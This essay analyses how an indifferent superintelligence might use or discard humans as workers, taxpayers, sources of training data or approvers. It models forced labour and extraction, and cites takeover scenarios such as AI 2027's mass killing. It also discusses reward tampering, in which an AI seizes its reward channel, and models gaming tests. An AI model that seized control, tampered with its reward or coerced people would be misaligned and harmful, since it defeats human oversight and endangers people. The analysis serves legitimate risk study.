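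Even if an AI needed real humans rather than substitutes, that would not give it a reason to treat them well. Shoppers who insist on real chicken have mostly bought birds raised in crowded sheds, because they care that it is chicken and want it cheap. Yudkowsky and Soares's hens are in the same position as those birds. The AI could likewise save resources on everything about humans that its goal didn't cover.

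The number of humans a superintelligence kept would depend on how its goal was built. An AI that valued humans as a collector values original paintings might keep a few, or one, and turn the rest of the planet to other uses. An AI that wanted a continuing supply, as meat eaters do, would have reason to breed them.

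## Human labour under a superintelligence

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, predicted that people would one day be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote that farmers mostly treat their animals kindly, and that machines would treat people kindly because machines would depend on them. He thought domesticated humans would probably live better than wild ones. But he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, so it is hard to tell how much of this optimism he meant.

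Butler imagined machines that needed people to build, feed and repair them, and to turn worn-out ones into new ones. He wrote that helping machines reproduce would "remain always in our hands". A few lines later he conceded that machines might develop their own reproductive organs, since people had every reason to want that. The equivalent in modern forecasts is factories in which robots build more robots.

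Even an indifferent superintelligence would need human workers until such factories exist, but it's hard to see why it would need them afterwards. Some shoppers insist on chicken from a real bird, but an AI that wants a power station has no obvious reason to care whether people or machines build it. How long people would stay useful as workers therefore depends on how soon machines could do all the physical work using fewer resources than people do.

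### More minds than hands

A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies of it at once, if it has enough chips. Building more robots takes longer. Partly for this reason, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to take over office work before physical work in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note published by the research organization Forethought. Their other reasons include that companies already have plenty of records of how people do office work, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Robots also seem to improve more slowly, doubling in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less.

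For a while, there could be an enormous supply of machine intelligence but few robots, so AI would have to rely mostly on human workers for physical tasks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that manual workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch their work and tell them how to improve it. The AI could also replan whole factories and coordinate very large numbers of people on one project. Office workers who had lost their jobs would move into manual jobs.

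They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and the former office workers might double the size of the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10. Human manual labour would be worth more to an AI at this stage than ever before, much as the cotton gin made pickers worth more to planters.

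*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes such a period. By mid-2028 an AI called Agent-5, which its makers wrongly believe they control, manages special economic zones full of new factories. It instructs workers in every detail of construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Nobody forces them to work there, but they have lost their old jobs and the zones pay extremely well.

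By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. By late 2029 people realize they are obsolete, and only a few niche industries still sell anything to the robot economy. Most people live on a generous basic income. In mid-2030 Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone because they are in the way of its expansion. In this scenario, human manual labour is important to the AI for about a year and a half, and most people survive for less than a year after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that this is only one of many possible futures, and they were much less sure of the years after 2026.

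### Robots in 2026

General-purpose robots are still rare, and estimates of their number vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects estimates for the first half of the year that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put Chinese shipments at over 40,000, or 97% of the world total. Even that is only about one new robot for every 85,000 workers worldwide. But shipments are growing fast, and one research firm put them at nearly four times those of a year earlier.

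The best robotic systems learn from human demonstrations and can carry out complex tasks they have seen before, but they are very likely to fail at anything else, according to an October survey of the field by MIT Technology Review, summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In one of the more encouraging results, a model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task. Some researchers think more training data will fix the failures on unfamiliar tasks, while others think the whole approach is wrong.

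Newman warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) against judging progress by demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Carscoops reports in *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) that people still work faster than humanoid robots in factories that have begun using them.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots mainly lack good control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. An AI that could do every remote job, including those that need spatial reasoning and quick reactions, should also be able to operate such machines. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and others doubt that methods that worked for language will work for robots. But a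 superintelligence would be better at robotics research than the people now disagreeing about it, so it could probably solve the control problem, though it would still have to build the robots.

### How long the shortage of robots might last

A superintelligence would have a strong incentive to build robots quickly. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours of work, which takes six weeks if it runs day and night.

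Binder estimates how fast an economy of such machines could grow, using government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. An ordinary economy gains little from building many more factories, because it has nobody to staff them. If factories can also make the workers, the economy can put most of its output into further growth. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods would double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

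Today's economy is not yet full of robots, however, and its total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. During this time investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and Binder thinks it plausible that *more* people would work in factories.

| Stage | Estimated length | Source |
|---|---|---|
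| AI directs human workers | About 18 months in the scenario | *AI 2027* |
| First doubling of total output, starting from today's factories | Several years | Binder |
| Early doublings once robots can build robots | Roughly a year each | Davidson and Hadshar; Binder |
| Doublings near the technological limit | Days or weeks each | Davidson and Hadshar |

The last row is speculative because it is based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. By comparison, the number of industrial robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

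A billion robots running day and night could work about as many hours as the world's 3.5 billion or so workers do now. Getting from 100,000 robots to a billion takes a little over 13 doublings, or roughly 13 years if the number doubles annually. But robots should become cheaper to make as factories gain experience, so the number could double faster over time. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the pace Davidson and Hadshar derive from the economy as a whole, the same growth would take just under six years.

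A superintelligence might therefore want large numbers of human workers for between a few years and fifteen years. The period could be shorter, because Binder assumes no new technology and a superintelligence would presumably invent some. It would not be much longer if robots could not do a few of the tasks. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of people. At one doubling a year, that growth would take more than four years, and the AI could use that time to automate the remaining work.

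### Trade, steal or tax

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, revised in June), the economist Henry Thompson tries to work out how an AI would treat people while it still needed them, using models that economists built for bandits and kings. In the paper, the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own and produce.

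If people can punish theft severely enough, and would find it worth the trouble, the AI buys the zinc it wants instead of stealing it. Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has rivals, each with its own territory. If the AI steals everything, people will move to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes less to keep them.

The main case for present purposes has a single dominant AI and nowhere to flee. In each period it can trade for zinc, steal all of it, or tax people by taking part of it and leaving them enough that they keep producing. It never trades, because taxing gets the zinc without payment. If it steals, it gets S the first time but only s in each later period, because people who lose everything stop producing much. If it taxes, it gets T every time. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a unit of zinc one period from now compared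 with a unit today. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing. The left side is the discounted amount by which stealing reduces what it can take in the next period. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes when 90δ is at least 60, which means δ is at least 2/3.

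| δ | Value of taxing forever | Value of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that it would rule as a "rational autocrat" and might limit its own power to encourage people to produce more. If it enslaved people instead, he thinks it would act as a rational slave-owner, providing food, health care and education when these raised output enough to be worth providing. He argues that the owner's self-interest would help protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

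The word "gratuitous" matters because the model gives the AI no reason to avoid cruelty that raises output. Many cotton planters whipped the people they owned despite having a long-term stake in them. The owner of a battery hen also provides food and shelter. People who cite factory farming fear something close to a rational slave-owner, so Thompson's argument, if it works, mainly shows that people would survive.

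A long life also might not make an AI patient in the sense the model needs. Suppose it can turn one unit of zinc into two within a year by building more machines. A unit that arrives next year is then worth only half as much as a unit today, even to an AI that expects to live forever. If the economy doubles once a year, as Binder estimates, δ is 0.5 and the AI in the example steals. Stealing and taxing break even at a doubling time of about 1.7 years. Early on, while output takes four years to double, δ is about 0.84 and taxing is better for the AI. Human output might grow along with the economy, which would favor taxing for longer. Growth must also slow eventually, when robots run short of energy, and a long-lived AI would then care more about future taxes, although by that time it would have another option.

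### An AI that can replace its taxpayers

Thompson's AI cannot replace people with machines. Suppose that it can. It seizes everything people have, worth S, and pays a one-off cost K for machines that take over their mines. From the next period on, the machines yield R each period after their own upkeep. Replacing people beats taxing them when

K < (S − T) + δ(R − T) / (1 − δ)

The first term on the right is the immediate gain from taking everything instead of a share. The second is the extra that machines yield in all later periods. With S at 100 and T at 40 as before, the AI should replace people if K is below these amounts:

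| Machines' yield (R) | Limit on K if δ = 0.9 | Limit on K if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 240 | 2,040 |
| 80 | 420 | 4,020 |

Once machines yield more than the tax, a more patient AI will spend more resources on replacing people, because it expects to benefit from the difference for longer. Machines can yield more than the tax without mining more than people do. The taxed population produces 100 and keeps 60, which leaves the AI with 40. Machines that produced the same 100 and used 40 in fuel and repairs would leave it with 60.

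People might keep their place for some time after replacing them became worthwhile. Davidson and Hadshar mention an estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% in a year. If K starts at 600 and falls at that rate, with δ at 0.9 and R at 60, replacement first becomes better than taxing forever in year two, when K is 216. But because K is still falling quickly, the AI does best to keep taxing until year five, when K is 47.

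The AI could also treat people more harshly in the meantime if it knew it would soon replace them. If it valued all periods equally but people would be useful for only two more periods, taxing them would bring in 80 and stealing from them 110. People would have to remain useful for at least three periods for taxing to bring in as much as stealing.

Thompson argues in a footnote that a dominant AI would value human output because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but its processing power could be more valuable for interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines, so it would leave zinc production to people. Comparative advantage also kept horses working alongside tractors, but only for a time. And while the superintelligence worked on engineering, it could have a much simpler program run the zinc mine instead of people.

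In his conclusion, he briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He writes that it would have little reason to steal from them, though its activities might harm them, and they could bribe it to do less harm. But an AI that needs nothing from people is hard to bribe, and it might still want the land.

The possibility of replacement affects Thompson's other cases too. A rival AI with plenty of robots would have no use for refugees, so people could no longer credibly threaten to flee to it. In his final case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, and people protect themselves by producing barely enough to live on until it pays them in advance. The AI pays only if β ≥ I/E, where β is another discount factor, E is what it gains by trading and I is what it gains by ignoring people and looking elsewhere. Thompson assumes E is larger than I. Cheap machines would raise I, and once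 I reached E, no AI with β below 1 would pay.

### Trading with ants

People who think a superintelligence would have no interest in dealing with humans often say that we don't trade with ants. A common reply is that we would if we could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, keep pests off crops and look for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs a few dollars if the food is sugar. For that, they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, and a human cleaner would charge more. But nobody can explain the job to an ant colony or promise to pay it.

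People have an advantage over ants as workers because an AI could explain a job to them. Those who make this argument usually accept that AI may eventually do everything humans do. But they doubt this will happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and they expect people to keep some niche uses in between. That expectation is reasonable for the period when an AI would have plenty of minds but few robots.

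Besides being able to talk, though, each side of a trade has to keep its promises, and there has to be no cheaper way to get the work done. If we understood ants well enough to hire them, we might also be able to breed ants that ate less, or build machines of the same size. Soares's remark about rearranging a person's atoms is the most extreme form of this objection, but ordinary robots that did the work for less would also remove the reason to trade.

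Slavery is a better guide than our treatment of ants to what happens when both sides can talk. American slaveholders shared a language with most of the people they enslaved and used it to give orders. Communication made enslaved people more useful to slaveholders, but enslaved people could not trade without the power to refuse.

Even people with no useful skills could offer to get out of the way. A householder might give ants a spoonful of honey to leave if the honey cost less than poison. An AI that wanted a valley might pay its residents to move for the same reason. But if the AI could obviously kill them, a threat might be enough, and would take fewer resources than paying them.

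### Wages or force

At first, an AI would probably do better to pay human workers than to force them to work. An AI with few robots would need human guards to confine the workers, and it would have to pay the guards or have them guarded too. Governments would notice labour camps while they still had armies that could shut them down. Forced workers might also damage the robots they were building. An AI that was better than anyone at office work could easily earn the money for wages by selling its services, which would take few physical resources.

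Suppose a paid worker produces 100 and receives 50, leaving the AI with 50. A forced worker produces only 80 and costs 10 in food and shelter and 40 in guarding, leaving 30, so the AI does better by paying wages. If drones then cut the cost of guarding to 10, the forced worker leaves it with 60, and force becomes more profitable. The cameras and microphones that let an AI teach people their jobs would also make guarding cheaper, because the AI could use them to see who was working slowly or trying to leave.

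Guarding people probably takes far fewer machines than replacing them. An AI could therefore go through a period, perhaps a few years, when it had enough robots to confine its workers but not enough to replace them. The argument from cheaper substitutes does not rule out forced labor during that period. Whether the AI used force would depend on how well people could still resist and how much output it would lose by doing so.

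People would have the most bargaining power before then, because they could refuse to build the robots. But they would find it hard to use that power, because each worker would gain from taking a very large salary and one person's refusal would hardly slow the factories. Similarly, Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil need their citizens less and often ignore them.

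Forced labour of this kind would look more like a prison camp than a chicken farm. A hen starts laying at about five months old, so farmers can profit from breeding more. A child takes about fifteen years to become able to do a full day's work. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be over 30,000 times as many by then. An AI that expected this growth would have no reason to raise children as workers, and little reason to protect its adult workers' health beyond the date when it expected to replace them.

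## Human data for training AI

Once robots could do all the work, an indifferent AI would have no use for human workers. But people also produce text, demonstrations and judgments, and AI companies have trained their models on these. An AI might keep people so that they keep supplying this data.

Data, unlike labour, can be used long after the people who produced it have died. A farmer who wants eggs tomorrow needs hens tomorrow, but a page written in 1950 can still be used to train any number of models. So in the substitution condition, V − U ≥ W, V is the value of what living people would add to the data an AI already had, not the value of all human data.

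### Text, demonstrations and ratings

Most human data goes into pretraining, which adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it can predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Large models train on more than ten trillion tokens from web pages, books and computer code. Predicting such varied text requires grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, which the model learns during training.

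Later in training, developers use demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate. For example, a lawyer might write an ideal answer to a legal question, or an accountant might record each step of filing a report.

Ratings show which of a model's own answers people prefer. A person reads two answers and picks the better one. Training can involve millions of answers, far too many for people to judge, so developers use the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers automatically. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the usual assumption is that a person would prefer A with probability

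1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

A modest amount of human judgment can improve a model considerably. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors supplied demonstrations and comparisons for some tens of thousands of prompts. People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. But as The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) points out, a preference between two answers is a crude signal, because it records which answer someone liked but not why.

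### A growing business

Companies that supply human data have grown very quickly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Surge AI, which hires skilled contractors to write and rate answers, had passed $1 billion in annual revenue. Its better-known rival Scale AI took in $870 million in 2024. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that three-year-old Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from companies that make large general-purpose models. The Information also found that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from at most $10 million a year earlier.

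Contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor's customers pay, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October.

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and $120 to software engineers. Those rates are among the highest. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job boards, found in early December that the typical advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

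This is not what one would expect if machines were simply replacing people as a source of data. Reuters (2025) reported that some investors doubted the business would last, because AI might take over the labeling, while others expected AI companies to need such services indefinitely. Since then, the work has both grown and changed. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that firms that used to sell mainly labeled data now also sell training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks for a model to attempt and an automatic grader. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000.

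Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* explains why a company would pay so much for one task. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, the computing costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. A badly made task therefore wastes far more money on computing than the company saved by buying it cheaply. Mechanize has an interest in high prices for tasks, but the reasoning is sound. Computing complements carefully written tasks, much as the cotton gin complemented cotton picking. This would stop being a reason to employ people once machines could write the tasks too. One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed already wondered how to make sure that contractors weren't just using language models.

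### Machines that write, judge and check

Model-written data is the most direct substitute for human data. A strong model writes questions and worked answers, and training another model on them passes on skills the first model already has. To go beyond those skills, developers can have a model attempt a hard problem many times and keep only the attempts that reach the right answer. AI companies reuse successful attempts from their training environments as training data. Model-written data has probably replaced human work most in writing routine demonstrations, since experts now earn their high rates on tasks that models still fail.

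AI feedback replaces the person who compares answers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model judged which of two answers better fitted a list of written principles. Those judgments were used to train the reward model in place of human ratings of harmfulness, though people still rated how helpful the answers were.

An AI judge is much cheaper than a human one. A contractor on Surge's platform earned around $30 an hour, so a five-minute comparison costs about $2.50. A model that used 3,000 tokens on the same comparison would cost 4.5 cents at Mechanize's price. But an AI judge has learned what people like from earlier human data, and it can have the same blind spots as the model it is judging.

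Self-play needs no examples from people if the rules determine who wins. The first version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, began by imitating millions of moves from human games. In 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played only against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) adapted the idea to programming. A language model invented coding problems and solved them, and a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model had learned to read and write from human text, but it needed no human-written problems for this further training.

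A program that checks answers can also replace a human judge. If the task is to fix a bug, the program runs tests on the code. Models sometimes find ways to pass without doing the task, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed named this as their main worry. For example, a model might look up a later version of the code in which a human programmer had already fixed the bug. Tests can also miss differences in quality, because many solutions pass and some are much better designed than others.

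Mathematics has stricter checks. In the proof language Lean, a small program can verify a proof step by step. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). An OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The main result has a Lean proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

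Lean can check a proof without anyone following every step, but someone has to make sure that the statement in Lean means the same as the original conjecture. People also posed the problems and wrote many of the definitions that Lean proofs rely on, but those are already recorded.

### Model collapse

In experiments on model collapse, models trained repeatedly on their own output got worse. This suggested that machines would still need people even if they could write their own training data.

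In the best-known experiment on training AI with AI-generated text, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new set of articles. They trained the next model on those articles and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, quality fell only slightly.

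When models train on synthetic data, rare things tend to disappear first. If a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved for a simple statistical model that training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse. They also found that mixing real and synthetic data could avoid collapse if the synthetic share stayed below a limit.

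Those experiments mostly threw away the old data at every step, which a developer has no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added each batch of synthetic data to the original data and all the earlier batches. They tested this on small language models trained on children's stories, and on models that generate images and molecules. Errors grew when synthetic data replaced the real data but not when it accumulated alongside the real data.

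A toy case shows why error stays bounded when generated data is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Suppose each "model" is just an estimate of people's average height, and the expected squared error from one batch of real measurements is 1. Each model generates a new batch of heights around its estimate, which is used to train the next model. If the new batch replaces the old one, each generation adds another 1 to the error. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so it adds 1/n² to the error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

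| Generation | Synthetic data replaces the original | Synthetic data joins the original | A new real batch joins the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping the original data stops the error from growing without limit, but in this toy example the accumulated synthetic data still does slightly more harm than good. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the same result, that a model trained on an accumulated mixture of real and synthetic data could end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% of real data changes the character of the problem. In the toy example, giving the original batch 1% of the weight and the newest synthetic batch 99% makes the error level off at about 50, which is still large.

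The last column of the table shows that only fresh data improves the estimate. This would be a reason to keep people only if the AI needed new data from them to match people, because "real" data in these experiments means data from whatever the model is meant to match. An AI predicting the weather could get real data from thermometers, and one writing software could get it by running the code.

A verifier can also supply information that the model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) identifies conditions, in a simple statistical setting, under which filtering synthetic data through a verifier improves the next model. The result depends on how biased and how selective the verifier is. If it rejects a kind of correct answer, retraining will tend to remove that kind of answer from the model. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026)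 cites experiments in which a verified selection of model-written data outperformed the unfiltered data and, in some settings, the full human-written dataset.

A stored archive is probably enough for gaining skills. Text from before about 2022 contains very little model output, and an AI could keep it indefinitely. A child hears or reads around 100 million words by the age of 13, so a training set of ten trillion tokens holds as many words as some 75,000 childhoods. Present models need far more text than a child does, but a superintelligence would presumably be better at learning, as at other cognitive tasks. The archive would still lack what people never wrote down, such as much of a craftsman's manual skill. A superintelligence might want living people to demonstrate such skills until its robots had practiced enough on their own.

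### Whether human variety would stay valuable

Another argument for keeping people is that they think differently from one another, so human advice would stay useful even to something much smarter than any one person. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives this argument some support. Liwei Jiang and colleagues sent open-ended requests to many language models and found that even models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river or a weaver.

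Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that designed AI minds could be more diverse than human ones and cheaper to run. Current models are alike partly because developers train them on much the same text and reward them for similar behavior. Someone who wanted variety could change the text, the rewards and the design of the models. Human variety is also limited, since all people have nearly the same kind of brain and a similar childhood.

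Variety is also hard to design, because a designer can deliberately vary only what it has thought of varying, and an outsider may be useful because they question something the designer never noticed. A superintelligence could partly get around this by relying on chance, for example by growing minds in random simulated environments and keeping those that solve problems the others can't. People would then be one source of surprises among many, and not obviously the best.

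The claim about running costs already looks plausible. A person who uses 100 watts and speaks roughly 16,000 words a day uses 540 joules per word. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT answer took about 0.3 watt-hours, which is about 3 joules per word if the answer has 375 words. A model that wrote 100 words of hidden reasoning for every word it showed would use around 300 joules per visible word, much closer to the human figure. These figures exclude the energy used to grow the food and make the chips, and they don't measure how valuable the words were.

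Advice from a different perspective is useful only if the recipient can tell when it is right. Yudkowsky and Soares note that doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. The doctors' different perspective seems to have introduced more errors than it corrected. A superintelligence might be better than a doctor at picking out the occasional good suggestion. But it would still need a reason to spend resources on keeping the person who made it, when designed minds might produce more good suggestions with the same resources.

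### Skills and preferences

Substitutes for human data work best where the right answer doesn't depend on people. The rules of Go determine whether a program has won, and running code shows whether it crashes. No such test exists for whether people would rather live near a forest or a city. An AI judge can predict their answer, often very well, but whether the prediction is right depends on what those people prefer.

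Unlike mathematical proofs, data about preferences also goes out of date. A survey from 1950 is poor evidence of what people want now. An AI that cared about giving people what they wanted would have reason to keep asking them, however large its archive was, but caring about them would be a better reason to keep them alive.

An AI indifferent to people would have little lasting use for data on what they want. Before it controlled the world, it could use such data to sell people things, win their trust or predict what they would resist. The data could be very valuable then, but people would provide it freely in ordinary conversation. Once the AI had control, knowing what people wanted would help only with managing them, and it would not need to manage people it had no other reason to keep. However, training on human ratings could produce an AI that wanted human approval for its own sake, and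 it is not clear that archived data would satisfy it.

If an AI wanted a steady supply of new human data, its treatment of the people would depend on the kind of data. Someone confined to a small room can compare pairs of answers all day, and an indifferent AI might keep people much as a farmer keeps battery hens, feeding them just well enough to keep their judgments reliable. New novels, inventions or jokes would be harder to get that way, because people draw on the rest of their lives to create them. The AI would have to give the people producing them more freedom and space, which would raise U and make designed minds cheaper by comparison.

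## Human approval as the thing an AI wants

An AI trained on human ratings could come to want people's approval for its own sake, and robots and stored data might not satisfy that desire. Of all the uses an AI might have for humans, this therefore seems the one where cheaper substitutes are least likely to replace them.

How an AI that wants human approval would treat people depends largely on what it counts as approval. If it wanted only a high approval score stored in a computer, it would have no use for people. If it wanted approving responses from humans, it might breed humans to give them. It would have a reason to leave people free only if it wanted the judgment of people who understood what they were judging and could safely object.

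### How training can produce the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score depends on what the model did, not why, so the model can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was. Another program, meant to diagnose pneumonia, learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

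Approval offers more room for this kind of mistake. When a rater picks an answer, a score goes up, a human gives an approving response, and a person who understands the answer may also judge it to be good. While these happen together, training does little to favor one over another as the AI's goal. In cases like those below, some happen without the others.

| What happens | AI wants a high score | AI wants approving responses from humans | AI wants the considered approval of free, informed people |
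|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sets its own score to the maximum | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| A drugged or deceived person approves | Counts only if it raises the score | Counts | Doesn't count |
| A creature bred to approve does so | Counts only if it raises the score | Counts if the AI classes the creature as human | Doesn't count |
| A free person who knows the facts approves | Counts only if it raises the score | Counts | Counts |

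### A high score needs no people

An AI that wanted a high score could take control of the computer that stores the score and set the number itself. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that such an AI would still be dangerous afterwards, even though it would already have the score it wanted.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI has to learn from experience what earns reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number on the box or whatever number the camera sees. The AI can find out which by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

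A capable planner would probably think this worth trying. If q is the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, G is what it would gain if that hypothesis were true, and c is the cost of the experiment, the experiment is worthwhile when

qG > c

Suppose q is only 1% and doing the experiment means giving up a day's reward. The AI should go ahead if success would be worth more than 100 days' reward, which it easily could be for an AI that expected to run for years.

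If the paper works, someone might still take it away, repair the camera or switch the AI off. The AI can always make its reward a little safer by building more defenses and using more energy for them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced AI would compete with people for the resources they need to live. Having a person type in the rewards wouldn't prevent this, since the AI could take over the keyboard.

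The argument explicitly assumes that the AI plans well over long periods, can win a conflict with people, and does not start with a strong leaning toward the hypothesis its designers intended. The last assumption is probably the easiest to doubt for an AI trained on human writing, which contains a lot about what people mean when they ask for things. However, the AI could learn what people mean without wanting the same thing.

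In the substitution condition, V − U ≥ W, V is zero for people once the AI controls its own score. Keeping a person to press the reward button would add a risk and no value, because the person could refuse. So an AI of this kind would have no reason to farm humans and some reason to get rid of them.

### Smiles, delighted users and approving creatures

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives some well-known examples of goals that do involve people. An AI told to make us smile paralyzes our facial muscles into permanent smiles. If its makers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make us happy instead, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centers of our brains. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which means satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

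Yudkowsky had earlier imagined an AI that learned to value smiling faces and filled the universe with microscopic ones, which would require no people. Bostrom's AI keeps its humans only because its goal refers to "us", and it has no reason to preserve anything about them beyond the smile or the pleasure.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to a commercial product. They imagine that a company trains a chatbot called Mink to delight its users so that they keep paying to talk to it, and ask what Mink would do if it were powerful enough to get whatever it wanted. In the simplest case, training works without complications and Mink wants delighted users. Even then, free people leading full lives would be a poor source of delight. Mink could get more from people it kept drugged, or from people it bred and caged to be delighted as easily as possible.

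Yudkowsky and Soares expect reality to be more complicated. People evolved to like sugar and then invented sweeteners that contain none. Mink might similarly come to prefer artificial conversation partners, which would be easier to delight than humans. With further complications, its favorite conversations might be strings of text that no person would ever write. In either case, a machine could replace the users, and Mink would have no reason to keep anyone in a cage.

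*AI 2027* has two endings, and the one in which companies keep racing includes something like a farm. The AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, sends drones after the survivors and stores scans of its victims' brains. Later there are engineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like rooms all day, reading reports of what is happening and excitedly approving of everything. Their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.

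In the scenario, such drives come from training. When a company trains a model to carry out instructions, the model picks up habits that tend to earn good marks, such as understanding the task clearly and presenting its results in the best possible light. An AI that was trained by presenting results to overseers in offices might well end up wanting an office full of overseers who are impressed with its work.

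None of this helps actual humans, because the people whose approval the AI was trained on are dead by the time the creatures exist.

### Why approving responses lead to breeding

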